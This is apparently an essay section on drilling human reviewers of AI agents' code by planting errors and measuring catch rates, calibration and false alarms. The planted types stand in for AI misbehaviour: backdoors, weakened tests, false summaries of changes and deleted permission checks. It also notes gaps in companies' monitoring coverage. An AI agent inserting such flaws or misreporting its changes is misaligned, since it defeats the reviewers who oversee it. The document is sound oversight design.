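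In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, first with feedback, then while seeing an AI's predictions, and finally alone. The AI was right 94% of the time, but one group saw cautious probabilities that understated its accuracy. That group's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Calibration did not improve in the groups that saw better-calibrated probabilities or plain yes-or-no predictions. Accuracy rose by three or four points in all the groups, so people who saw the cautious probabilities seem mainly to have learned to avoid extreme answers.

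Making a company's monitors sound less certain for this reason would be premature, because reviewers also need to know how far to trust the monitors. Reviewers might adapt, though. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people got better with practice at interpreting an AI's confidence, even when the signals were the reverse of what one would expect. But reviewers can learn how far to trust an AI and still misjudge their own ability.

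The timing of feedback may affect how readily people flag errors. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d') did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people received feedback after every item, perhaps because they learned nearly every time that there had been nothing to find. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the average may be exaggerated.

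Summaries at the end of a block did not have this effect, but only one publication had tested them. It is therefore reasonable to give reviewers a weekly summary of their catches, misses and false alarms, followed by one conversation about their calibration graph. Presenting the drill as a lesson in people's limits may help too, though the evidence from driver training is thin.

### Who should see the results

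There is little direct evidence on who should see which drill results, so the choice depends mostly on what each audience needs to know. Engineers need to see their own forecasts and results, including their misses, because they can't judge their own accuracy from a department's average. Managers mainly need totals for each type of error. A dozen cases per engineer is far too few to rank them.

The public needs to know what the drill covered. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's assessment of its monitoring covers only its "most-used internal platform", and that OpenAI reports monitoring only most of its deployment settings. A catch rate from one platform would reveal little about the others, so a company that publishes a catch rate should also name the systems and types of error it left out.

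### A programme worked through

Suppose 20 engineers review 2,500 changes a week from AI agents. The security team chooses four types of error: backdoors, weakened tests, false summaries of what a change does, and deleted permission checks. It plants 59 of each, because catching all 59 would give 95% confidence that the miss rate for that type is below 5%. Planting all 236 errors takes about five weeks at 50 a week.

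Before the drill, the engineers forecast their catch rates and study examples of the first three types. They see no examples of deleted permission checks, so their results on that type give some idea of how they handle flaws they haven't been taught to spot. The team also adds 400 changes that experts have verified as sound, including some that look odd. If the engineers reject 20 of these, their measured false-alarm rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between about 3% and 8%.

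Each week the engineers learn how they did on the three types they studied and on the sound changes. Results on deleted permission checks stay secret until the end, because feedback would turn the test into a lesson. If an engineer rejects one of these changes, someone on the security team answers any questions as though the change were real. After five weeks, everyone receives a report like this:

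| Type of error | Taught beforehand | Planted | Caught | Miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | 59 | 59 | Below 5% |
| Weakened test | Yes | 59 | 59 | Below 5% |
| False summary | Yes | 59 | 59 | Below 5% |
| Deleted permission check | No | 59 | 59 | Below 5% |
| All other types | No | 0 | – | Unknown |

The last row is there to prevent overconfidence. If the four drilled types make up 60% of real faults, this perfect result supports a field detection rate of at least 57% (0.60 × 95%). The true rate could be anywhere from 57% to 100%, depending on how many of the other faults the engineers catch. Even the 57% figure holds only if the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones and the engineers stay as alert after the drill.

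The limits also apply to the department as a whole, not to any one engineer, who will have seen only about 12 planted errors. Each limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so to be 95% confident in all four at once, the team would need 86 planted errors of each type, or 344 in total, which would take about seven weeks.

Even excellent reviewers will usually miss at least one case. A department that truly catches 99% of every type has about a 9% chance of catching all 236. One miss among 59 raises the upper limit on the miss rate for that type from 5% to about 8%, which may still be acceptable. The team should decide in advance whether it is, so that nobody is tempted to discard an awkward case afterwards.

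The security team must also keep planted errors from reaching customers. It keeps a list of every altered change, and the release system blocks anything on that list. The team removes each error soon after the engineer's decision, before an AI agent builds on it. At the end, someone who did not plant the errors checks that the team has removed all 236.

Planted errors also have to stay out of the AI's training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers may treat a tired reviewer's approval as a sign of success when they retrain a system. If an engineer approved a planted backdoor and the company then used that approval in training, the AI would be trained to treat backdoors as good work.

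### Cost, trust and suspicion

The programme would take about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks for one person, if each planted error takes two hours to write and check and each of the 636 planted and verified changes takes 20 minutes to review. A small company could test fewer types of error and report more of them as unknown, which would be more useful than planting five errors of every type and calling the result a pass.

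Keeping reviewers attentive without drills is also expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose research is summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, conclude that the pay needed to keep people checking rises steeply as AI errors become rarer. Planted errors could lower that cost by giving reviewers more frequent catches for employers to reward. The reward might also encourage reviewers to look for planted errors rather than real ones, so it should rise with catches and fall with false alarms.

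Staff may resent being deceived, as some employees did in phishing simulations. The mammography study suggests that an organisation can be open about a programme without revealing individual tests. All 14 radiologists had given written consent, yet none reported recognising a planted case. An employer could likewise announce the drill programme, explain how it will use the results and promise to keep individual scores out of performance reviews.

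Drills could also make reviewers too suspicious. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them flag too many cases. Withholding feedback doesn't reliably prevent this. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that as targets became rarer, people without feedback started to flag more, while those with feedback flagged less. The verified changes let the security team notice such a shift. If false alarms double while catches barely rise, the team should plant fewer errors and remind engineers how rare real ones are.

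### When reviewers learn the drill

Engineers who face the same kinds of planted error every year will come to recognise the security team's habits. To limit this, the team can avoid reusing errors, ask different people to write them and include a type the engineers haven't seen before in each year's drill. If engineers keep improving on the familiar types but do no better on each year's new one, they have probably learned to spot those types rather than a general skill.

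A company can also check the drill against real defects if it records when people discover each one, as Chan and colleagues propose. They say that defects are fairly easy to define for code, but that many changes are partly human-written, so a company may need to label which parts came from an AI. If engineers catch more planted errors every year while the same share of real defects still reaches production, the company should stop citing the drill as evidence that its review is improving.
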